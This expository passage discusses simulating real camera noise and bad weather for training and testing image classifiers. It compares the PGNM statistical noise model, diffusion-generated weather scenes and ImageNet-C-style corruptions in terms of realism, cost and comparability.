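Researchers can train a network to produce noise or weather from examples instead of writing down the physics. *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) does this for noise with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators.

Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, found that a much simpler statistical model can do better. It has two parts, and both come from measurements on pairs of clean and noisy pictures. The first filters random Gaussian values so that neighbouring pixels and colours are correlated as they are in real noise. The second converts each filtered value $t$ into an amount of noise $n$ that suits the pixel's clean brightness $x$:

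$$n = F_x^{-1}(\Phi(t)).$$

$\Phi$ gives the percentile of $t$ on the bell curve, and $F_x^{-1}$ gives the value at the same percentile of the noise measured at that brightness. For example, a value at the 90th percentile of the bell curve becomes the value at the 90th percentile of the measured noise.

On the SIDD phone pictures, PGNM matched the distribution and correlation of real noise better on average than the networks it was compared with, even though it ignores the texture around each pixel. This may be because SIDD keeps noise that a phone's own denoiser would normally smooth unevenly. A denoising network trained on PGNM's noise also came closest to one trained on real pairs of noisy and clean pictures, but it was still 0.72 dB worse. Real pairs are therefore still the better training data where they exist. PGNM needs such pairs to begin with, but it can then add new noise to any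 number of clean pictures.

There is better evidence for using learned weather as a test, because Loiseau and colleagues compared their generated street scenes with real ones. With SDXL, the larger generator, the correlation with performance on real scenes was about as high for rain (0.90) as for fog, and slightly lower for night (0.84) and snow (0.82). About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result. For snow, this is not clearly better than ImageNet-C, whose snow did about as well in Agnihotri and colleagues' experiment, although they tested different networks.

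Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated scenes to adjust a single number that scales a network's confidence in its answers. This made confidence match accuracy better in real fog, rain, snow and darkness for more than 90% of the 40 networks. Using real bad-weather pictures for the adjustment worked even better.

### The price of realism

A realistic simulation usually imitates a particular camera. PGNM needs a separate fit for each combination of camera and ISO, and Song and Rodríguez Muñoz had to leave out one iPhone 7 picture because they had no pairs for fitting at its ISO setting. *ELVIS* (2025), which deals with dark video, notes that one physical noise model required meticulous experiments and that a learned one needs retraining for each new use. *Dark Noise Diffusion* (2025) also reports weak results for unseen camera settings. *GuidNoise* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by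 copying the style of noise from a single pair of pictures. It was trained on phone pictures but also imitated noise from larger cameras fairly well.

RAW images are scarce too. LOD and the Nikon set in RAW-Bench have only a few thousand pictures each, so a classifier test on RAW files would be far smaller than ImageNet-C and would probably have fewer classes.

Realism also makes scores harder to compare. Researchers have published ImageNet-C results since 2019, so a new classifier can be compared with all of them. If one laboratory simulates a Samsung phone and another a Canon camera, their scores come from different tests. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* partly addresses this by giving its corruptions the same average SSIM as their ImageNet-C counterparts at each severity, although equal SSIM doesn't guarantee equal difficulty.

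Controlled tests are still needed alongside real captures. When Yuan and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet-ES Diverse experiment, Lens no longer helped on average, and they could not establish why. With ImageNet-C, anyone can change one setting, rerun the program and see what caused a difference.

Simple corruptions are therefore still useful for quick checks, such as whether a new version of a classifier has become more sensitive to blur, or at what noise level it starts to fail. Neither check requires the blur or noise to look like a camera's. More complicated simulation is easier to justify for training, where it has measurably improved results on real dark and blurred pictures. Before it is used as a test, it should be shown to predict how models rank on real images better than ImageNet-C and clean accuracy do. So far, the evidence for that comes mainly from street scenes in bad weather.
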